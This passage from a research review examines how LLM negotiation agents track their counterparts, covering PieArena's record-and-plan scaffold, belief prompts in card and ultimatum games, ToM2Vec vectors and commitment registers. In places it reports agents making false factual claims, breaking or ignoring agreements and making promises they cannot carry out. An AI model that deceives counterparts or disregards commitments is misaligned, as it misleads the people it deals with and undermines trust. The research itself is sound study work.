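Claude Sonnet 4's notes contained 1,510 unsupported beliefs, compared with 233 in the notes of two people who had only the transcripts. Claude judged both sets. In a check of one conversation, about 73% of the mismatches it reported in its own notes were real, compared with 52% of those it reported in the people's notes. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, though the difference is large. Many of the unsupported beliefs may have been harmless, such as the belief that the searcher intended to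 follow directions. But if a negotiating agent writes down a guess about the seller's priorities and later reads it as a fact, its notes could prolong a misunderstanding.

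## Does it help if the agent keeps a written record of its counterpart?

Keeping a written record of the counterpart probably helps some language models reach better deals. Most of the evidence comes from PieArena, where Zhu and colleagues had agents update a private record before each message and then plan what to say. Several models reached better deals this way, while the strongest models' results hardly changed. But the agents also more often failed to reach a deal, and the experiments don't show whether the records were accurate.

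### What the agent writes down

An ordinary agent in PieArena reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes its next message. Zhu and colleagues added a scaffold (extra prompts and code around the model) with two steps that the other side never sees. In the first step, called state tracking, the model updates a written record based on its instructions, the transcript and the previous version of the record. In the second, it uses the record to plan its next message.

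Take the buyer and seller from the earlier example. The buyer has offered a mid-range price for fast delivery and a three-year contract. The seller opened with a high price, slow delivery and three years. It has since come halfway on delivery and hinted that it could go faster if the price stays high. In PieArena's format, the buyer's record might look like this:

| Field | What goes in it | The buyer's record |
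|---|---|---|
| Offers | Each side's latest terms | Us: mid-range price, fast delivery, three years. Them: high price, slow → mid-range delivery, three years |
| Best offer so far | The counterpart's best complete package | High price, mid-range delivery, three years |
| Patterns | Concessions, resistance, questions and conditions | Moved on delivery, held firm on price. Faster delivery if the price stays high |
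| Value map | How much each issue matters to the counterpart | Price: high (hypothesis). Delivery: low (hypothesis). Contract: not yet |
| Constraints | Limits, deadlines and must-haves | Not yet |

The agent labels each entry in the last two fields "stated" if the counterpart said it, or "hypothesis" if the agent inferred it. It rates an issue high if the counterpart explicitly prioritizes it or keeps resisting on it, and low if the counterpart concedes it readily.

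The prompt also has rules for updating the record. The agent must not invent facts, and it writes "not yet" where it has no information. It keeps important facts until something updates or contradicts them, shows each change as old → new, and removes entries that no longer apply. It summarizes the conversation instead of copying sentences from it.

The planning prompt instructs the agent to open ambitiously and to trade issues that matter little to it but a lot to the counterpart. If the last message didn't change the counterpart's position, the agent should try something else. If the counterpart proposes worse terms than its own best offer so far, the agent should hold the counterpart to that earlier offer. The agent then writes down a goal for the round, the terms that could change, its tactics and a package to propose.

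In the example, the goal would be fast delivery, and the package would combine it with a high price and three years. The buyer might write that it can meet the seller's price if the goods arrive within a week. This package is worth 70 points to each side, while the seller's last offer was worth 45 to the buyer.

The format has no instruction to look for issues on which both sides want the same outcome, which the agents in Li and colleagues' study usually missed. It also has no entry for what the counterpart believes about the agent, so the buyer isn't reminded that the seller may not know how much delivery matters to the buyer.

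### Better deals, but fewer of them

Zhu and colleagues tested the scaffold on 13 models from 2025 in a negotiation between a firm and a short-term consultant. The two sides had up to six rounds to settle the start date, division, city, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. Both could gain by trading one term for another, because the consultant valued a dollar of signing bonus more than a dollar of salary, up to a limit, and the firm especially wanted to fill certain positions.

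Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times without the scaffold and 20 times with it on both sides. Joint value is the surplus that a deal creates beyond what both sides would get by walking away, as a share of the most they could create. For comparison, 23 pairs of business-school students averaged 87.4%. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Joint value without scaffold | Joint value with scaffold | Deals without (of 20) | Deals with (of 20) |
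|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 | 20 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 | 19 |

Six of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students without the scaffold, but none did with it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, but they were already close to the maximum.

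These averages include only negotiations that ended in a valid deal. PieArena defines a failed negotiation as creating no value. If failures count as zero, Claude Opus 4.5 still improves with the scaffold, from 76% to 90%, but Grok-3 falls from 81% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 52%. Across all 13 models, the average is 79% without the scaffold and 78% with it.

Failures rose from 20 to 38 out of 260 negotiations, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Some failures may have been clerical, because a valid deal required both agents to report exactly the same terms and to respect limits such as the cap on the bonus. The comparison also favors the version without the scaffold, because Zhu and colleagues chose most of the models partly for completing this same negotiation in six trial runs without it.

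When different models negotiated with each other, they reached a deal about as often with the scaffold (91%) as without it (92%). So the extra failures may be specific to the consultant negotiation or to models facing their own copies. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold protects against poor performance. That is true of the deals the agents made, but it may not hold when failed negotiations are counted, since the employer's agent failed to hire anyone in 8 out of 20 attempts.

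### The record without the plan

The scaffold combines a record with a plan, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the record alone to see how much it contributes, using the same negotiation and 12 of the models. The record alone significantly improved deals for three of the 12 models, compared with six for the record and plan together.

Planning looks about as important as tracking by the number of significant results, but that number doesn't distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one with no improvement. The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen deal made with the scaffold was better than one made without it, counting ties as half, so 50% means no difference.

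| Model | Record only | Record and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 94% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 78% |
| o4-mini (high) | 72% | 66% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 83% |
| Grok-3 | 61% | 89% |
| Grok-4 | 61% | 48% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 46% |

The chance averaged 65% with the record alone and 67% with the plan added. Seven of the 12 models did better with the record alone. The record therefore seems to provide most of the average benefit, though some models apparently need the plan too.

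Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest example. Without the scaffold, nearly all its deals were worth about 80% of the maximum, so it seems to have settled for a similar kind of deal each time. A record alone barely changed this, but adding a plan did. This would make sense if the model already understood its counterpart well enough but had trouble turning that understanding into offers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It clearly improved with the record, but most of that gain disappeared when it also had to plan. Each model had about 20 negotiations in each condition, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The tests also checked only for improvements, so they couldn't have detected a model getting worse.

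The record's benefit may have other explanations. Writing it gives the model an extra chance to think before it replies, and some of its fields only track offers. Comparing the full record with a record of the offers alone would show whether the entries about the counterpart's goals add anything. Testing the plan alone would also help, since agents in the car sale in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gained nothing from the give-and-ask template when they used it without a running record.

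The most direct test would compare the value maps with what the counterparts wanted. PieArena's eight performance measures include joint value, honesty and arithmetic, but not the accuracy of the record. TERMS-Bench measured agents' beliefs but apparently gave them no running record.

### When only one side keeps a record

A company would want to know whether keeping a record helps its agent against a counterpart that may not keep one. PieArena's main experiments can't show this, because both agents in a match appear to have used the same setup.

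In the matches between different models, each model played every other model six times in each role. In the negotiations with several issues, Claude Opus 4.5's average share of the joint value fell from 58.9% without the scaffold to 50.8% with it. Its opponents had the scaffold too, and some of their shares rose: ERNIE 4.5's from 42.4% to 53.1% and Grok-3 Mini's from 44.8% to 53.0%. The average over all the models has to stay near 50%, so when some models gain, others must lose. Claude's smaller share therefore does not by itself show that the scaffold made it a worse negotiator.

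PieArena's skill ratings have a similar problem because they measure each model relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5's rating on these negotiations rose slightly with the scaffold even though its share fell. Gemini's share also fell, from 47.1% to 44.5%, which made the other models look better by comparison.

Only one comparison tested an agent both with and without the scaffold against opponents who had none. In it, GPT-5 tried to buy a property from business-school students, in 34 negotiations with the scaffold and 34 without. It captured 62% of the surplus with the scaffold and 58% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

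This is weak evidence against keeping records, because GPT-5 was one of the models that gained least in the consultant negotiation, and a sale where only the price is negotiable offers no trades to find. In a job negotiation over seven issues, GPT-5 took 46% of the surplus against students, but it used the scaffold every time, so the result doesn't show how it would have done without one. A better test would give the scaffold to only one of two copies of a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, in a negotiation with several issues.

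### What the extra steps cost

The scaffold adds two steps before every message, so it makes each negotiation slower and more expensive. It also seems to make some models worse at arithmetic. At the end of a negotiation with several issues, each agent had to report what the deal was worth to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 80.0% of the time without the scaffold and 56.8% with it. Grok-3 Mini fell from 80.6% to 62.5%, and o4-mini from 95.8% to 83.5%.

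The stronger models had less trouble. GPT-5.2 was right every time with or without the scaffold, and Grok-4 improved slightly with it, from 93.5% to 95.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the record and plan lengthen an already long prompt, so weaker models have more text to handle when they do the calculation.

Across more than 3,000 deals, agents that calculated more accurately than their counterparts didn't get a larger share. But with the scaffold, one model, GPT-4.1, agreed to a deal worse than walking away in about 10% of cases, up from 3%. A company would also want to check its agent's result before reporting it.

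The scaffold's effect on honesty varied by model. A judge model found that with the scaffold, false factual claims per message rose from 0.33 to 0.46 for GPT-4.1 and fell from 0.27 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from the complete scaffold, so they don't show whether the record or the plan was responsible.

### Asking for beliefs without keeping a record

An agent can also write down what it thinks about the other players just before it acts, without updating an earlier record. Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, tested this in Guandan, a Chinese card game in which four players in two teams try to get rid of their cards first. They can't see one another's hands, and partners can't talk.

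A first-order prompt asked the model to infer what cards the others might hold and how they were playing. A second-order prompt also asked what they might believe about the model's own intentions. The model wrote its answers from the history of the game and used them to choose a move. Each model played 40 games against each of three opponents: random play, a program with fixed rules, and DanZero+, a strong program trained on the game. Scores could range from −4 to 4:

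| Model | No belief prompt | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.26 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Six of the seven models improved with either belief prompt, and Baichuan2 13B got worse with both. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from the second-order prompt came against DanZero+, where its average score rose from −2.97 to −0.88. The first-order prompt didn't help it against that opponent. Thinking about what others believe may be most useful against a skilled player, but the evidence for this comes from one model over 40 games.

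A trained program also narrowed the models' choices to five moves. Without the program, GPT-3.5 scored −2.13 with no belief prompt and −1.59 with one. With the program, those scores rose to 0.68 and about 0.98. The program therefore helped far more than prompting the model to think about the other players. Yim and colleagues also merged two of the later steps when they added the belief prompts, so the prompts may not explain all of the improvement seen with them.

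In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. Their version gave players up to five rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed. Six models, instructed to be greedy, fair or selfless, played 2,700 games in total.

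In some games, both players reasoned before each decision about their own beliefs and goals, the other player's, or both. In other games, they reasoned step by step without a set focus or got no reasoning prompt. The players could see the conversation so far, apparently including their own earlier reasoning, so that reasoning worked a little like a running record.

The best prompt depended on the decision. Yadav and colleagues scored how far each choice was from what they expected a person with the same attitude to do. For example, they expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70% of the money. Proposers came closest to the expected choices when prompted to think about the other player, but they did almost as well with no reasoning prompt. Players deciding which offers to accept came closest when prompted to think about both sides. For rejecting offers, that prompt did worse than ordinary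 step-by-step reasoning.

The results differ when measured by the number of deals reached rather than by similarity to human behavior. When a fair proposer faced a greedy responder, GPT-4o reached a deal in 3 of 10 games without a reasoning prompt and in all 10 with any of the reasoning prompts. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in all 10 games without a reasoning prompt, but in only 6 when prompted to reason about both sides. For all six models, step-by-step reasoning led to at least as many deals in this pairing as any belief prompt. Some of the benefit of belief prompts may therefore come from reasoning before acting, whatever the reasoning is about.

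Yadav and colleagues didn't check whether the agents' inferences about each other were right. Neither game shows whether keeping a record works better than inferring the same beliefs from scratch, which at least gives an agent the chance to drop an earlier mistake.

### How a wrong guess can stay in the record

Suppose the seller in the example mentions early on that its workshop is busy and the delivery date is its main concern. The seller may be bluffing or having a bad week, but the buyer records "delivery: high (stated)". The buyer then sees nothing to trade and proposes three years with price and delivery both halfway, which gives each side 60 points instead of 70.

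The buyer's own behavior can then keep the error in place. Under its rules, the buyer keeps important facts unless something updates or contradicts them, and it never offers a high price for fast delivery because it expects the seller to refuse. Accepting such an offer would have been the clearest sign that the record was wrong, but the seller never gets the chance. If the seller makes a small concession on delivery, the buyer has evidence for both a low rating and a high one, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

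A record can also make an agent overconfident, because the agent may count the same evidence more than once. PieArena's agents receive both their previous record and the full transcript, so they see an old concession again each time they update. In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, a buyer who counted the same concession three times would be 98% sure that the seller cared most about price, when the evidence supported only 80%. PieArena's records have no probabilities, but repeated counting could still turn a cautious guess into a firm belief.

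The "hypothesis" label gives the agent a reason to question an entry, and the tracking prompt includes a warning against committing too much to weak evidence. Both could help with unsupported beliefs like those in Claude Sonnet 4's notes on the search team.

The labels record where a belief came from, not how likely it is to be true. A bluff is labelled "stated", which looks more reliable than "hypothesis", even though a hypothesis based on a pattern of real concessions may have better evidence behind it than anything the seller says. This is a practical problem in PieArena, where Gemini 3 Pro made 0.45 false claims per message in multi-issue negotiations, even with the scaffold. The planning prompt has no instruction to treat the two labels differently. It includes targeted questions as a possible tactic but doesn't require the agent to test a hypothesis before basing an offer on it.

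Zhu and colleagues didn't test the record without its labels, so it isn't clear how much protection the labels give in practice. Researchers could find out by putting a false entry in an agent's record and counting how many rounds it stays there with each label. They could also have the agent reassess its counterpart from the transcript every few rounds, without seeing the old record, and compare the new assessment with that record.

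Mistakes could last longer when agents meet the same counterpart repeatedly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, agents assess after every game how far they can trust each counterpart. They score it on five fixed kinds of behavior, choose their own criteria, or give feedback that a Bayesian formula turns into a trust score. A formula like this counts each piece of feedback once, but the score still depends on whether the language model judged the counterpart's behavior correctly.

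Other systems do more of the updating outside the language model. The trading agent in *TradeWar* (2026) updates its opponent profiles by fixed rules, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) stores beliefs as explicit probabilities outside the model. *Belief-State Engine* also includes a tracker that stores beliefs in words, to test whether any written belief is enough or whether the probabilities matter.

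## Can a separate program track the counterpart better?

A language model that keeps its own notes can count the same concession twice or treat a guess as a fact. A separate program can avoid some of these mistakes, and in simple bargaining games one such program predicted agents' next moves better than a large language model did. It is less clear that better predictions lead to better deals. In TERMS-Bench, even ideal beliefs helped most agents only a little, so how an estimate enters the agent's decision also matters. Some of the clearest gains come from software that stores and enforces what the two sides have agreed, without tracking the counterpart's goals.

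### Keeping track of who knows what

SymbolicToM, an early program of this kind, tracks what the characters in a story know (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023, *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*). It gives each character a graph that links people, objects and places through facts such as "the celery is in the basket". Other graphs record what one character thinks another believes, and one records what is actually true.

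Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob then moves it to a box. The program reads the story one sentence at a time. For the last sentence, a language model states that the celery is now in the box. The program works out who was in the room and replaces the old fact with the new one in those people's graphs. Alice has left, so her graph still has the celery in the basket.

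To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, the program picks the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes. It gives the language model only the sentences that graph is based on and asks where the celery is, so the model no longer has to reason about beliefs.

On a standard set of such stories, this raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 92%. On three sets of altered stories, GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% without the graphs and 100% on all three with them. A GPT-3 model trained on the original stories scored 98.5% on those but only 32% to 68% on the altered ones.

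The method works because the stories state every fact and a simple rule determines who learns it. In a negotiation between two parties, both sides read every message, so the rule would give them identical graphs of the conversation. An agent can only estimate the other side's priorities, and a graph whose links are either present or absent cannot represent probabilities. The method might be more useful with three or more parties, when some of them talk privately and an agent has to remember who has heard what.

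### Predicting the reply to each possible offer

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2021), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built an agent that haggles over used goods. Before it speaks, the agent predicts how its opponent will respond. It stores an estimate of which of seven types the opponent belongs to, and a small neural network updates that estimate after each of the opponent's messages. The types range from stubborn to cooperative and differ in wording and in how fast they concede.

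For every move it could make, such as offering $230, the agent considers how it might word the message, predicts the opponent's replies and estimates how well the negotiation would go after each reply. It then combines these estimates with a policy it has already learned by trial and error:

π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(*V*(*a*) ÷ β)

Here π₀(*a*) is the probability of move *a* under the learned policy, and *V*(*a*) is the average value the agent predicts after making that move. A smaller β gives the predictions more influence on the choice.

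Yang and colleagues compared the learned policy with two versions that predict replies. Only one of these explicitly estimates the opponent's type. The last column gives the agent's average share of the price range, with a failed negotiation counting as zero:

| Agent | Deals with cooperative opponents | Deals with competitive opponents | Deals with all seven types | Average share, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
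| Learned policy only | 57% | 42% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Predicts replies | 76% | 34% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Predicts replies and estimates type | 88% | 44% | 56% | 0.47 |

The estimate of the opponent's type was right 44% of the time averaged over all turns, and 69% of the time after six of the opponent's turns, compared with 14% for a random guess. A rough estimate was apparently enough because it fed directly into the prediction of the next reply. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that predicting the next move was more closely linked to good results than inferring preferences was.

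However, Yang and colleagues wrote the opponents' rules themselves and gave each type of opponent characteristic words. They also trained the network on correctly labeled examples, but real suppliers aren't labeled. The agent bargained only over price, so it learned how its opponent haggled but never had to find out which of several issues the opponent cared about most.

### Predicting an unfamiliar agent from a few games

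A company usually knows how a regular supplier behaved in earlier deals. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used this kind of history to predict whether an agent would accept an offer and what it would offer next. In the two games studied, pairs of agents either divided a sum of money or negotiated the price of a single item.

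The program stores a table with one row for each decision. Each row contains the round, the offers so far, the public rules of the game, a numerical summary of the messages and a marker for the agent. It also contains some internal values from a small language model, called the Observer, which processes the situation as if it were making the decision. The program discards the Observer's answer.

TabPFN, a model designed for tables, makes each prediction from up to 3,000 rows about other agents and the rows from the counterpart's earlier games. Each new game adds rows, so nobody has to retrain the model. The rows about other agents came from 13 language models. The test agents came from a set of 91 that students built at a hackathon in December 2025. These all ran on two closely related Gemini models but had different prompts and code.

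The table shows how well each method predicted acceptance after 16 earlier games. The score is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more acceptable than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Dividing a sum | Agreeing on a price |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Tabular program without the Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
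| Tabular program with the best Observer | 0.831 | 0.852 |

Gemini saw the counterpart's earlier games but not the rows about other agents, so part of the tabular program's advantage comes from having more data. The earlier games mattered most when agents divided a sum. Without them, the best score was 0.67 for dividing a sum and 0.81 for the price game. Removing the marker that showed which rows belonged to the counterpart lowered the score for dividing a sum from 0.831 to 0.779, slightly more than removing the Observer did.

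The Observer's own answers were poor, scoring 0.585 in one game and 0.464 in the other. Its internal values alone scored 0.701 and 0.536. The small model therefore contained useful information that its answers didn't reflect, which is another reason to be careful about measuring an agent's beliefs just by asking it.

The program also predicted the next offer. When the agents had $10,000 to divide, the Observer reduced the typical error from $552 to $473. It made no clear difference in the price game, where past offers already predicted the next one well.

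These predictions cover the counterpart's moves, not its goals. A buyer could try several offers in the table and choose the one with the best combination of value and chance of acceptance, much as Yang and colleagues' agent does. But Shapira and colleagues didn't have any agents use the predictions to bargain, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra accuracy would help.

### Vectors instead of words

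Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, moved the counterpart model inside the language model, where it takes the form of ten vectors, or long lists of numbers. During training, a copy of the same model plays the partner and reasons privately about its next move. The researchers take the model's internal values at ten points in that reasoning. They then train the agent to predict these values from only what the agent itself can see, by reducing this error:

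error = 1 − (1 ÷ 10) Σ cos(*ẑ*ₖ, *z*ₖ)

Here *z*ₖ is one of the partner's vectors, *ẑ*ₖ is the agent's prediction of it, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. During a game, the agent generates ten new vectors before each decision and can use them in its reasoning and its move. This adds about 10% to its response time.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B in 100 negotiations, using the six-party building game from Abdelnabi and colleagues. A deal needed the agreement of at least five parties:

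| Version of the agent | Deals | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62% | 59.2 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to consider the others | 68% | 61.5 |
| Trained to summarize its partner's reasoning in words | 64% | 60.8 |
| Trained to predict vectors | 71% | 65.6 |

The paper's main text describes the improvement in the deal rate as significant, but the tests in its appendix don't support this. None of the differences was clearly larger than chance would produce, and chance could easily account for the difference from the simple prompt.

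The evidence is stronger in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. Vectors raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7, while the version trained to use words scored 97.6. An agent that could read its partner's actual thoughts scored 117.7, so vectors produced about half of the possible gain. The agent with vectors also answered questions about its partner more accurately. It identified the partner's current task 62% of the time, up from 53%, compared with 59% for the version trained to use words.

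Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that an agent that uses words commits to a single view of its partner, while vectors can represent several possibilities at once. But a written record can also list several possibilities with their probabilities. The version trained to use words summarized only one line of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how vectors would perform against a written belief state.

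People can't read the vectors, which makes mistakes harder to find and correct than in a written record. If the buyer's record wrongly rates delivery as the seller's top priority, a manager who knows the seller can change the entry. An auditor can also check later what the record contained when the agent made a bad offer. With vectors, they could ask the agent about the seller's priorities, but its answer might not match how the vectors affect its decision.

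Researchers can test whether the vectors contain particular information. In one test, they gave the model some vectors based on the partner's real situation and others based on false versions of it. In 98.6% of cases, the model assigned the partner's actual reasoning the highest probability when given the real vectors. This is good evidence that the vectors contain something specific about the partner, but researchers can check only one guess at a time this way.

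Written notes have a similar weakness, because an agent may not act on what it writes. But a person can test this by changing an entry and seeing whether the next offer changes.

### A register of promises

Better predictions may not stop agents from breaking agreements. In the resource game, agents broke them almost as often when they could see each other's projects as when they couldn't. A commitment register addresses this more directly. It stores each promise that both sides have accepted, and software checks an agent's final action against those promises.

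Take the scenario in which two agents share ten units of stone and agent A needs stone in threes. A proposes to take six units and leave four for B, and B accepts. The register might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Terms | A orders no more than 6 stone, and B no more than 4 |
| Acceptance | A proposed this in its first message, and B accepted in its reply |
| Applies to | This round's orders |
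| Supply | 6 + 4 = 10, which is available |
| Status | Open |

A then tries to order all ten units. The software holds the order because ten is more than six. A can correct the order or ask B to release A from the promise. If A corrects it, both agents can earn points instead of nothing. The check only compares numbers, so it works even if A has forgotten the agreement.

However, the terms have to be exact. If B had agreed only to take "some wood", the software would have nothing to compare B's wood order with. Yao and colleagues also counted commitments that the partner never explicitly accepted, and a register of accepted promises would miss those.

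Several recent designs would store more. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the condition that activates a task and the criterion for completing it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) gives the example of a company buying a block of hotel rooms. The record links the accepted offer to evidence that each agent had authority to agree, and the seller can confirm the sale only by allocating the rooms in the same step. A register should also check whether an agent can do what it promises, because *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise actions they have no means of carrying out.

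### Do stored agreements help?

Yao and colleagues didn't test a register in their game, but two other experiments come close. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Colored Trails, a board game in which players pay colored chips to move. Two copies of a model could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced the promises. Across six models, agents failed to pay 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. An agent could fail deliberately or because it had run out of chips.

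In another version, the agents first negotiated a contract. A separate language model turned it into a list showing who would pay for each square, and both agents had to approve the list. Software then made the payments. The pairs' average score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61% without a contract.

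Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. A language model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. Both players finished only 46% of the time. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and usually neither kind covered enough. But agents with ordinary-language contracts seem to have relied on them too much, proposing only 1.4 of the additional payment deals they needed per game, compared with 3.0 for agents with coded contracts.

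Enforcement didn't make the agents better at bargaining. When only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but made no clear difference to the stronger player's score, even though the stronger player could have asked for something in return. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that contracts encourage cooperation. Of the four mechanisms it compared, contracts and third-party mediators worked best among capable models.

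A register also has to show when a promise no longer applies. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* with an office assistant that promises, for example, to book a room for Alice once an agenda is final. Someone then cancels the booking. Only Alice, or a person whom she or company policy has authorized, can release the assistant from its promise.

Without a register, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 67% of the promises that someone entitled to cancel them had cancelled, Gemma-4-12B carried out 53%, and gpt-6-luna carried out 21%. When the models kept a register of each promise and its status, these figures fell to 6%, 4% and 0%.

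But the ledger also made the models more likely to drop promises when the wrong person cancelled. Five models recorded these cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. A paragraph explaining who may release a promise reduced the rate to 0% for gpt-6-luna, but it was still 68% for Llama-3.1-8B. gpt-6-luna responded entirely correctly in 83% of runs with both the ledger and the paragraph, and in 49% with the paragraph alone. The other four models improved by only 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

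A register of promises can be harmful if it leaves out their status. Gemma carried out 53% of cancelled promises without a register, and 74% with one that showed only to whom the assistant owed each promise. That register still described the cancelled promises as open. Adding each promise's status cut the figure to 32%.

The models in this experiment updated the ledger themselves, and no software checked their actions against it. The experiment therefore tested whether recording promises helps, while Wyse and colleagues tested automatic enforcement. Neither study tested a register that warns an agent and lets it reconsider.

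*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested software that checks messages against the rules of a negotiation before the other side receives them. With 30 trials per condition, the checks made outcomes less variable for both models. Structured rules raised the success rate to 100%, from about 97% for one model and 93% for the other. The checks concern how agents negotiate and don't ensure that they keep the agreement.

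### Bluffs and changing goals

The accuracy figures can't rank these approaches, because each study measured something different. The approaches also differ in what they need and in how easily people can inspect them:

| Approach | What it needs beforehand | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief graphs | No special training, but clearly stated facts | Yes |
| Reply prediction | Thousands of conversations, and labeled types for the best version | Mostly |
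| Tabular prediction | Many decisions by other agents, and ideally earlier games with the counterpart | Partly, because the Observer's values are only numbers |
| ToM2Vec | Training games that include the partner's private reasoning | No |
| Commitment register | Exact terms that both sides have accepted | Yes |

Tabular prediction could have an advantage against a counterpart that often bluffs, because it learns from what agents do and not just from what they say. If a seller has called several offers final and then accepted less, the program can learn that this seller is likely to do so again, without knowing the seller's true limit. This wouldn't help with a new seller, and a clever seller could hold firm in several small deals to influence the prediction for a large one.

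The 2021 agent would probably be easier to fool because it infers the opponent's type partly from the opponent's wording. Yang and colleagues didn't test opponents that sounded cooperative while refusing to concede. ToM2Vec learns to predict a partner's private reasoning, which could include a plan to bluff, but its negotiation training used copies of the same model, and the experiments included no negotiation against a party instructed to deceive. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* includes a party that secretly prefers no agreement, but it studies explicit trust scores rather than learned vectors.

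A register doesn't depend on the seller being honest about its priorities, but the seller can still lie about what was agreed. Suppose the seller promises fast delivery and later writes that both sides dropped this term. Only the buyer can release the seller from that promise, so the software should leave the entry open until the buyer confirms the change.

None of these experiments tested a counterpart whose goals changed during a negotiation. The 2021 agent's opponents kept the same type throughout. If a supplier changed its priorities, its old games could outweigh its new ones in tabular prediction. Shapira and colleagues avoided a similar problem by treating each revised version of a student's agent as a new agent, but a buyer may not know that its supplier's agent has changed.

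ToM2Vec generates its vectors anew before each decision, which may help. In one test, a partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes in a kitchen. As the partner moved towards the dishes, the agent's vectors increasingly favored the explanation that the partner wanted a dish. But the partner never turned around, so the test doesn't show how quickly the agent would drop an estimate that had been right until then.
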